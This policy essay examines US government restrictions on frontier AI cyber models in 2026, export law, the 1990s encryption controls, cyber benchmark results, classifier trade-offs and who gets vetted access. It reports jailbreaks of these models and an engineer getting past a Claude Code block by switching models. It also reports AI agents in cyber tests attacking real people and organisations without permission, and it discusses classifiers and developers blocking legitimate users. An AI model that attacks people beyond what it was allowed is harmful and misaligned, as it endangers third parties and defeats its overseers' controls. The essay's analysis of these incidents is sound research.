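On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards.

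Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government was worried about the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that conversations between Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and US officials prompted the order.

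David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He thought the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known.

Both accounts of the refusal could be true, since a company that thought the fault trivial would have had little reason to withdraw a model over it. Anthropic argued more persuasively that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, companies could hardly release new models, because no developer was likely to make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Many security experts also objected to the directive. But Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set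 out in law.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government partly relented and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" US organisations, including many large companies, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). For a few days, Anthropic needed the government's permission to serve customers it had previously been free to choose. It restored access to both models on 1 July.

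### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day the government eased the ban on Mythos. The company had planned to offer the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* reports that the White House approved the partners, which would have given officials more control than OpenAI's description suggests.

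No published order required OpenAI to agree. The company said this kind of government approval shouldn't become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), but thought cooperating was the best way to get a wider release. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

The restrictions in the two cases covered different things. GPT-5.6 was a general-purpose model, so for twelve days most customers also went without whatever it could do for spreadsheets, translation and ordinary programming. OpenAI's own methods, such as refusals and vetted access, would have let the company withhold the hacking abilities and sell the rest.

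### Did export law allow the June directive?

The Commerce Department didn't publish its legal basis. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein writes that the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which rest on a 2018 statute. The regulations cover technology as well as physical goods. Under their "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

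New export rules can take months, but the US Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The regulations tie these letters to particular dangers, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service, so a ban covering every foreign national is unusually broad.

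How strong the government's case is depends on what it was trying to control.

A ban on sharing would most easily apply to the model's weights, because they are technology that someone could copy and take abroad. Such a ban would affect foreign employees at Anthropic, perhaps including people needed to fix the jailbreak. It would not affect ordinary customers, because they never receive the weights of Fable or Mythos.

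The government could instead control dangerous answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, some of which are hacking tools. An exploit that Fable wrote for a user in Moscow might qualify as technology, while an ordinary answer such as a recipe would not. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was in dispute.

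The broadest theory, that export law covers all remote use of the model, is also the weakest. Renting software over the internet hasn't traditionally counted as exporting it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export law to some remote access, which suggests many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it. This isn't conclusive, because legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has.

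Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, and more plausible than the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Selective treatment doesn't invalidate an export order, but it makes the security explanation less convincing, especially after Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

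A company has little time to test such arguments in court. Wilfully breaking an export order can be punished by up to 20 years in prison, and the 2018 statute exempts these orders from the law under which courts ordinarily review federal agencies' decisions. A company can still argue that the government exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but the only safe course is to comply until a court rules.

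*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the US law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check AI users' nationality. A developer that already knew which customers were American might have kept serving them in June, though California's discrimination law limits what else it could do with that information.

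### Is this licensing in practice?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now runs a licensing system without admitting it. In his account, the order created a way to test models, the directive showed what could happen to a company that displeased the government, and OpenAI then waited for approval that no law required it to get.

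Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. The administration reportedly finished the full framework in early August and declined to publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in Lawfare that October, pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

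The secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. Conner says a president could approve one company's model and delay a competitor's, or give early access to one political party, but has no evidence that either has happened. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS, and said the administration hadn't hired the experts it needed.

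It is reasonable to reply that a developer could in principle refuse the next request and see what happens. The order disclaims licensing, OpenAI agreed to wait, and the government has publicly used its legal power against only one company. Just Security argued after the order that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute.

But few companies would want to try after watching Anthropic lose two models on a Friday evening. US courts also recognise that an official can coerce without giving a formal order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a New York regulator would violate the First Amendment if she pressured insurers to drop the NRA because of its views. An AI developer relying on that ruling would first have to show that releasing a model is protected speech, which is uncertain. *A First Amendment Approach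 to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections whether or not weights count as speech.

Later reporting supports Conner. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. VandeHei, who runs Axios, doesn't name the models or say what would have happened if their developers had released them anyway. If the report is right, leading American developers already treat government approval as a condition of release. They lack the protections of a normal licensing system, such as published criteria and a way to appeal.

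Conner thinks the government should keep some of this power. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review, and cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts.

Either version would be easier to apply to hosted models than to open-weight ones. Export rules generally don't cover published technology. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. The US government has even less influence over a Chinese company that posts its weights online.

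### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The US government has tried to restrict dual-use software before. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, and in the early 1990s the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, so some made weaker versions for foreigners. Netscape's browser, for example, used 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for most other users.

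A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one encrypted Netscape session in eight days using about 120 computers.

Bristows explains that the controls failed mainly because strong encryption was available elsewhere. People around the world were using a free program called PGP, and US authorities investigated whether its author had illegally exported a munition. Eventually the restrictions were hurting American companies without keeping encryption from anyone, and the government relaxed most of them in 2000. By then a federal appeals court had ruled that requiring a license to publish encryption code violated the First Amendment, but then withdrew the decision to rehear the case.

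Bristows gives two reasons why controls on AI might last longer. Unlike PGP, the best models run on their developers' servers, so a developer can withdraw them, as Anthropic did in June. Leading models also need expensive hardware, so someone who stole the weights might not be able to run them.

The first difference is important, but it protects only models that stay on those servers. The second is already less of an obstacle. The engineer whom Claude Code blocked in November finished the job by renting access to GLM-5.3 on European servers. If open-weight models stay only a few months behind, an export order can delay foreign attackers for about that long. That delay could still be useful if defenders use it to fix flaws, but a permanent ban would increasingly affect only honest customers.

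The 1990s export controls also caused harm that took years to appear. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys, which programmers had never removed. A weakened version of an AI security tool for foreign customers could likewise leave flaws in software that Americans also use.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

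Encryption became central to the debate again at the end of 2026, this time because AI models had become good at attacking it. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government. Google also told officials of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent, according to VandeHei.

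None of the companies had broken the internet's encryption, but VandeHei reports that they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics intended to withstand future quantum computers.

On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption standards (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some systems in current use (PBS News, 2026, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*). Officials said the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe how the mixed messages helped send cryptocurrency prices down sharply.

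The next day the New York Times reported that the NSA had gone further in private. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any later work to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company agreed. One fear was that China might steal the work.

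This request went beyond sales and asked the companies to stop developing the capability. The NSA had tried something similar in the early 1980s, when it was worried by academic work on codes and persuaded some researchers to send it their papers for review before publication. The review was voluntary, partly because the NSA had little power to compel them. US law restricts information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, but has no equivalent rule for mathematics. The government could plausibly use export controls to keep an unpublished attack from a company's foreign employees, but a general ban on the research, or on publishing it, would face a serious First Amendment challenge.

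Anthropic and OpenAI responded on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They defended the research as a way to give defenders time to act, and didn't announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

They announced that they had limited access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they were also strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

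Under the last restriction, a university cryptographer who asks Claude to look for weaknesses in a common cipher may now be blocked in the same way as a bank that asks for an exploit. The companies mentioned no exception for vetted researchers. There is a good case for being stricter here than with ordinary software flaws, because a vendor can often patch a flaw in days, while replacing a cipher means changing every system that relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations will take longer.

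The same facts also support letting more people do the research. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many of them have tried to break it and failed, and they can't examine attacks that two companies keep to themselves.

The government has presented all this as cooperation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the companies had committed in the "White House Accord" to act responsibly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed this voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight in September. The White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

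On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It told Lotz (*NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026) that it was helping the companies protect their research from foreign spies. The NSA did not quite deny asking for a pause in one field. If the companies agreed to one, there was no public order that a customer could read or challenge.

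## Does withholding hacking abilities reduce harm?

Withholding hacking abilities has probably delayed some attackers by a few months, and some defenders have used that time well. But other companies caught up faster than Anthropic expected, and no published study seems to have measured how many attacks the delay prevented.

Withholding hacking abilities is meant to give defenders a head start. If a bank can use Mythos to find a flaw in its payment software in April, and thieves don't get an equally good tool until October, the bank has six months to fix the flaw. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives this reason for restricting Mythos Preview. It warns that if someone released a similar model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could soon exploit flawed software cheaply.

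Giving defenders a head start reduces harm only if attackers lack an equally good tool, the restricted model stays with approved customers, and defenders fix the vulnerabilities they find. In 2026, each of these was only partly true.

### How soon could attackers get something as good?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI needed a few weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its test results for GPT-5.5 on 30 April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, averaged 52.4%.

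AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, did so in 3 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10.

A difference of one attempt in ten is weak evidence that one model is better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later tests in which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. Anthropic may therefore have kept a lead, but a much smaller one than it had predicted.

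The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could use the OpenAI model. But the public version had safeguards against writing exploits, and an attacker would have to get past them to use it as a substitute for Mythos Preview.

Some attackers may be able to get past a model's safeguards with jailbreaks. In February, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. However, reported jailbreak success rates can exaggerate the danger. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried 225 attacks on each of two older models, asking for help with explosives, phishing and hacking. An automated judge counted 40% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a human reader found no usable harmful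 content in any of the answers. For GPT-4o, the automated judge's figure was 60.9% and the human reader's was 45.8%. Only one person checked the answers, and three other automated graders rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's as harmful. By all three graders' ratings, GPT-4o was still much easier to misuse.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

An attacker with an open-weight model doesn't have to defeat a developer's classifiers, so the lag between open-weight models and the best closed ones is the better measure of how long a head start lasts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 (released in June) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February) on short cyber tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5 (the previous November) on simulated network attacks.

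Open-weight models were also cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model. AISI cautioned that its results didn't predict how quickly open-weight models would match the gains Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

A partial answer came the same month, when the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of the Moonshot model with the filtered training data. On a benchmark of building exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running an attacker's own code on the target, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

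But Kimi K3 did finish the 32-step network attack once in 10 attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar progress on the firm's own test of long attacks. Every model the firm knew of scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to succeed in early 2026, and Kimi K3 succeeded a few months later.

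| Results published | Model | Who could use it | Network attack completed, out of 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Organisations Anthropic chose | 3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The public, with safeguards | 2 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Organisations Anthropic chose | 6 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5, later tests | The public, with safeguards | 3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Anyone who downloads the weights | 1 |

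How long the head start lasted therefore depends on what the attacker wanted to do. An open-weight model that could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network appeared about three months after Mythos Preview. It was tested on AISI's simulated network, which has no defenders or alarms and gives the model a foothold inside from the start, so a real company should be harder to attack. In July, attackers still had no open-weight model that could reliably produce exploits for a well-protected browser. That gap had probably narrowed by November, when people were using GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues found could build complete exploits on its own.

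Defenders get a new head start each time a developer limits a stronger model to approved defenders. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then exceeded that trend. By the time attackers can download a model like Mythos Preview, approved defenders should have a better one, though they may still have a backlog of unfixed flaws that the older model found.

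### Does the software around a model matter as much as the model?

Riegler and colleagues argue that governments restrict the wrong thing, or at least too little. A model usually works inside other software that gives it tools, divides the job and checks the results. If that software supplies much of the hacking ability, an attacker may be able to make up for a weaker model with better software.

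To test this, they planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines. They took a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and put it inside a system that included conventional security-testing tools. The whole system found all nine flaws. When the researchers removed the parts they had built by hand, the same model couldn't trigger any of the nine, although it pointed to the faulty line for two.

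The gap between nine and zero is a good reason to ask what a cyber test measures. We can learn less from it about attackers, because conventional tools did nearly all the work in the full system, and attackers had such tools long before Mythos. The researchers had also improved their system over five versions against the same nine flaws, so they admit it would probably do worse on unfamiliar code. They don't claim that the surrounding software matters more than the model, because they never tried a larger one.

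A separate project, AgentFlow, is more worrying. Its researchers automated the search for better software to surround a model, and with an open-weight model they found ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten. Few casual attackers could copy the project, though, because it ran 192 graphics processors for a week.

The main objection is that good surrounding software takes expertise to build. Without that software, the small model found almost nothing, so withholding the strongest models may still stop a typical attacker. Riegler and colleagues accept this, but reply that governments are mainly worried about state-backed groups and organised criminals, who have the expertise, and that anyone can reuse the software once someone publishes it.

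Both points seem right. Withholding a model probably delays unskilled attackers the longest and does least to stop the most capable ones. Riegler and colleagues themselves call restrictions on models necessary but not sufficient.

### Have restricted models leaked?

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group, which talked on a private Discord channel, reached the model through a contractor's systems. Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) cited a report that the group had used the model ever since and still had access, but hadn't used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that its core systems were affected.

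David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable. Anthropic had approved only about 40 companies, but thousands of their employees probably had access. The risk grows with every organisation a developer approves. The group seems to have gained access to the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out.

There seems to be no public record of a vetted customer deliberately using Mythos or one of OpenAI's cyber models to attack someone. This is mildly reassuring at best, because the developers hold most of the evidence and a successful attacker has little reason to reveal which model they used.

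However, restricted models have caused trouble even when approved users were running them. AISI disclosed that during a routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. OpenAI's test agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July. Vetting customers does not prevent this kind of harm, because the testers were allowed to have the models.

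### Did defenders use the time?

Large companies found and fixed many flaws. In the first month or so, about 50 Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in version 150 of its Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had helped it find 22 in version 148.

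Mozilla's example is the clearest success, because users received the fixes. The effort took roughly two months of work by more than 100 developers, according to the programmer pancake (2026) in *Myths in R2Land*. Anthropic's larger figure counts flaws that partners found, but outsiders can't tell how many the partners have fixed.

More information is public about open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 97, according to figures passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patched. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but nearly 4,500 reported flaws had no known fix.

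Anthropic's models have flagged 37,966 suspected security flaws, most of which nobody has checked. Outside security firms have reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% of those to be real.

Critics think the results are worse than they look. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, with just 15 new ones since early September. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 217 covers only flaws that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, whereas the higher count of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch.

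VulnCheck's own earlier post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), supports the higher count. It noted in September that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, so maintainers had patched about 208 more by November, not 15. That is still slow, given that Anthropic added almost 12,000 candidates in the same period.

### Why patching is slower than finding

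Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they have to read each vulnerability report, decide whether it matters, write a fix and test it. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

Poor reports waste some of this time. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads work on the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos that were described as confirmed. Hours of checking turned up one real vulnerability, which was minor. VulnCheck says that of 34 later reports published by curl, the project decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine.

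Others have had better reports. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes a free scanner that open-source projects have been able to sign up for since October. It sends them findings from Mythos and other Claude models, with proposed fixes. Pancake, who maintains the code-analysis tool radare2 almost alone as a hobby, received 372 well-documented reports one night and spotted no false alarms among them. He had already fixed the bugs that OpenAI's Daybreak found earlier in the year. But his project's policy is to disclose and fix known flaws within 24 hours, and one person can't handle 372 in that time.

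Defense seems to be limited more by the people available to check and patch flaws than by the models. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, companies used it with Opus 4.7, which was already public, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They moved faster than open-source projects mainly because they were fixing their own code. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reports. A longer head start for defenders would therefore help less than one might expect unless someone also paid for more checking and patching.

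Delay in reporting flaws also wastes some of the work of finding them. Of the flaws whose details Anthropic had revealed by September, maintainers had patched 18 before Anthropic reported them. If other researchers can find a flaw while it waits to be reported, attackers may find it too.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. Outsiders need better evidence than a company's totals, but Anthropic can't publish details of an unpatched flaw without helping attackers, and security researchers normally wait up to 90 days before publishing such details. Anthropic's ledger now includes coded entries that let outsiders check later whether it has changed its claims.

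A patch also protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can help attackers find the flaw it fixes. That is riskier now that a model like Mythos can turn a known flaw into an exploit within an hour. So far, VulnCheck has found attacks using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that most of the flaws were never very dangerous. But the count would also be low if defenders had fixed the dangerous ones in time, so we can't tell from it whether early access prevented attacks.

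### What does it cost defenders?

Defenders lose time and tools whenever a restriction covers them too. In June 2026, after the government's order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dozens of security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that cutting off access could slow the people who find and fix flaws before hackers use them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*).

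Peter Swire, a former adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama who now teaches cybersecurity, agreed with them. He said banks and other critical businesses should scan their own systems with the best AI available. He added that the US harms its own security if its allies can't protect their power grids and hospitals.

The signatories were objecting to an order that took the models from everyone, including approved defenders. Their letter doesn't show that developers should sell exploit-writing to anyone who asks. But their argument applies equally to a bank that a developer hasn't approved, because the bank has to defend its systems with weaker tools.

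Classifiers burden each person less but affect many more people. When malicious requests are rare, as they probably are, even an accurate classifier will mostly block honest users. In an invented example, customers send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so only about one in 106 blocked requests comes from an attacker.

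To avoid this, the classifier would have to wrongly flag far fewer legitimate requests. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one legitimate request in 10,500. Developers could loosen the classifier, but more attacks would get through. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts would give an attacker slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer can ban an account that keeps triggering the classifier, but a banned attacker may open another account.

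Vetting helps because the developer no longer has to judge each request by its wording alone. Suppose 8,000 of the 9,999 wrongly blocked requests come from security professionals, who apply for trusted access and get it. Suppose also that one of the 95 blocked attackers gets through vetting, perhaps with a stolen account. The developer stops blocking requests from vetted customers and leaves the classifier on for everyone else.

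| Invented example, per 1,000,000 requests | Classifier for everyone | Classifier for unvetted customers only |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests blocked | 9,999 | 1,999 |
| Malicious requests blocked | 95 | 94 |
| Malicious requests that get through | 5 | 6 |

In this example, vetting blocks 8,000 fewer honest requests but lets through one more malicious one. Whether that is better overall depends on what the extra attacker can do. An approved account may give access to a model that writes complete exploits, so one bad approval could do more harm than several malicious requests that get past the classifier on a public model. That is a good reason to keep monitoring vetted customers and to withhold some abilities from the lower tiers.

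Vetting also makes the remaining blocks easier to justify. If most honest testers have approved accounts, an unapproved customer who asks for an exploit is more likely to be an attacker than before. But this holds only if honest testers can get approval in time. The classifier won't be able to distinguish an independent researcher who doesn't qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access, or a bank still waiting for an answer, from an attacker.

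## Who should decide which customers get access, and by what standards?

Developers should probably keep deciding individual applications, because they can act quickly and can usually see how a customer uses a hosted model. But they have reasons to refuse too many people and to favour their own partners, so someone else should set minimum standards and hear appeals. At present, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises rejected applicants a reason or an independent appeal.

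### The case for leaving it to developers

Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms partly because, he said, Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and few people outside Anthropic were better placed to judge that. The people who test Mythos likewise know which exploits it writes well and how its safeguards fail, while Saif Khan, the former Biden adviser, says the Trump administration hasn't hired the experts it needs. But a developer also has to judge the customer, and it has no such advantage there. A health regulator probably knows much more than Anthropic about how exposed a particular hospital is. Developers can also share what they know about a model, as they do when government institutes test it before release.

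Developers can act before any law is in force. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview about nine months before New York's RAISE Act takes effect. OpenAI, worried about delay, said government approval shouldn't become the usual way to release a model. However, developers have been quicker to restrict access than to widen it. Organisations that Anthropic hadn't chosen waited from April to October for a regular way to apply for Mythos.

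A company that will be blamed for an attack can reasonably ask for a say in who gets the tool. Under the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie drafted and the UN endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid contributing to abuses even where a government fails to prevent them. But a company is more likely to be blamed for approving a customer than for refusing one. If a vetted customer used Mythos to attack a power company, people would ask why Anthropic had approved that customer, but if hackers broke into a hospital that Anthropic had turned away, hardly anyone would connect the break-in with the refusal.

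*Free to Choose* (1980), by Milton and Rose Friedman, argues that a drug regulator who approves a dangerous drug gets the blame, while the patients who die waiting for a good one go unnoticed. A developer that fears blame will likewise tend to refuse access too often, but so will a government licensing office.

Amodei also said that Anthropic couldn't "in good conscience" accept the Pentagon's clause. This argument is strong when a company objects to what the customer wants to do, as the drug makers objected to executions. It is much weaker against a bank that wants to test its own server, because Anthropic doesn't think the test is wrong and only doubts whether the applicant is really the bank. Outsiders could set rules on what counts as proof of identity without making anyone at Anthropic act against their conscience.

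### The case against

In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Amodei said that no one had, and that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such important decisions about AI. The Irish Times opinion article *Should decisions about whether AI can be used in war be left* (2026) argues that individual companies shouldn't decide on military uses. The Pentagon similarly complained about a supplier's "veto".

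A developer could reply that its customers can leave more easily than people can leave a government. That reply was weak in April, when Mythos Preview had no close substitute, but it is stronger now that there are several. However, the people who depend on a customer's security can't switch as easily. A patient whose records are on a hospital's server had no part in choosing the hospital's software or the AI company that refused the hospital access.

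Developers may also favour their partners. Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI cybersecurity's "kingmakers", because security companies now compete partly on which models they can use. It adds that selective access lets both developers make money from dangerous abilities while they consider going public. Madhavi Singh complained that Project Glasswing included CrowdStrike but not smaller security firms.

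Anthropic can defend choosing large partners because their patches protect many people who never use Mythos, as Mozilla's did. That is a good reason to admit Mozilla first, but it doesn't explain why a small security firm should wait six months, unless Anthropic had too few staff to vet the firm or too little computing capacity to serve it.

### Who went without in 2026?

By early June, Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. That left out nearly all small security firms and open-source maintainers. Anthropic said it was limiting access out of caution, and Dianne Penn, a product manager there, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative with Fable 5 as well.

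Anthropic did more for these groups in October, when it introduced Defense Access and the free open-source scanner. It announced the scanner as part of a new "Cyber Mission", and acknowledged in the announcement that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough and that maintainers and infrastructure operators were severely short of resources (Anthropic, 2026). It also started a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides models and on-site engineers to the people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. Sending engineers makes sense, because a water company with no security team can't do much with a model alone.

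ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access to Anthropic's Mythos in June after a US export order, while Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, both American, kept the preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). ENISA runs a public database of software flaws, so it had an obvious use for the model, but the order determined who kept access regardless of an organisation's conduct or how well it could use Mythos. A fairer application process at Anthropic wouldn't have helped ENISA, because Anthropic had to obey the order.

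It is less clear who decided to exclude Britain's AISI. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of US organisations on 1 September. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before a release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that similar American bodies did get access, which led to fears of a "protectionist" trend. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

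A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models from UK* (2026) says the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". By then, Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model to AISI (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026).

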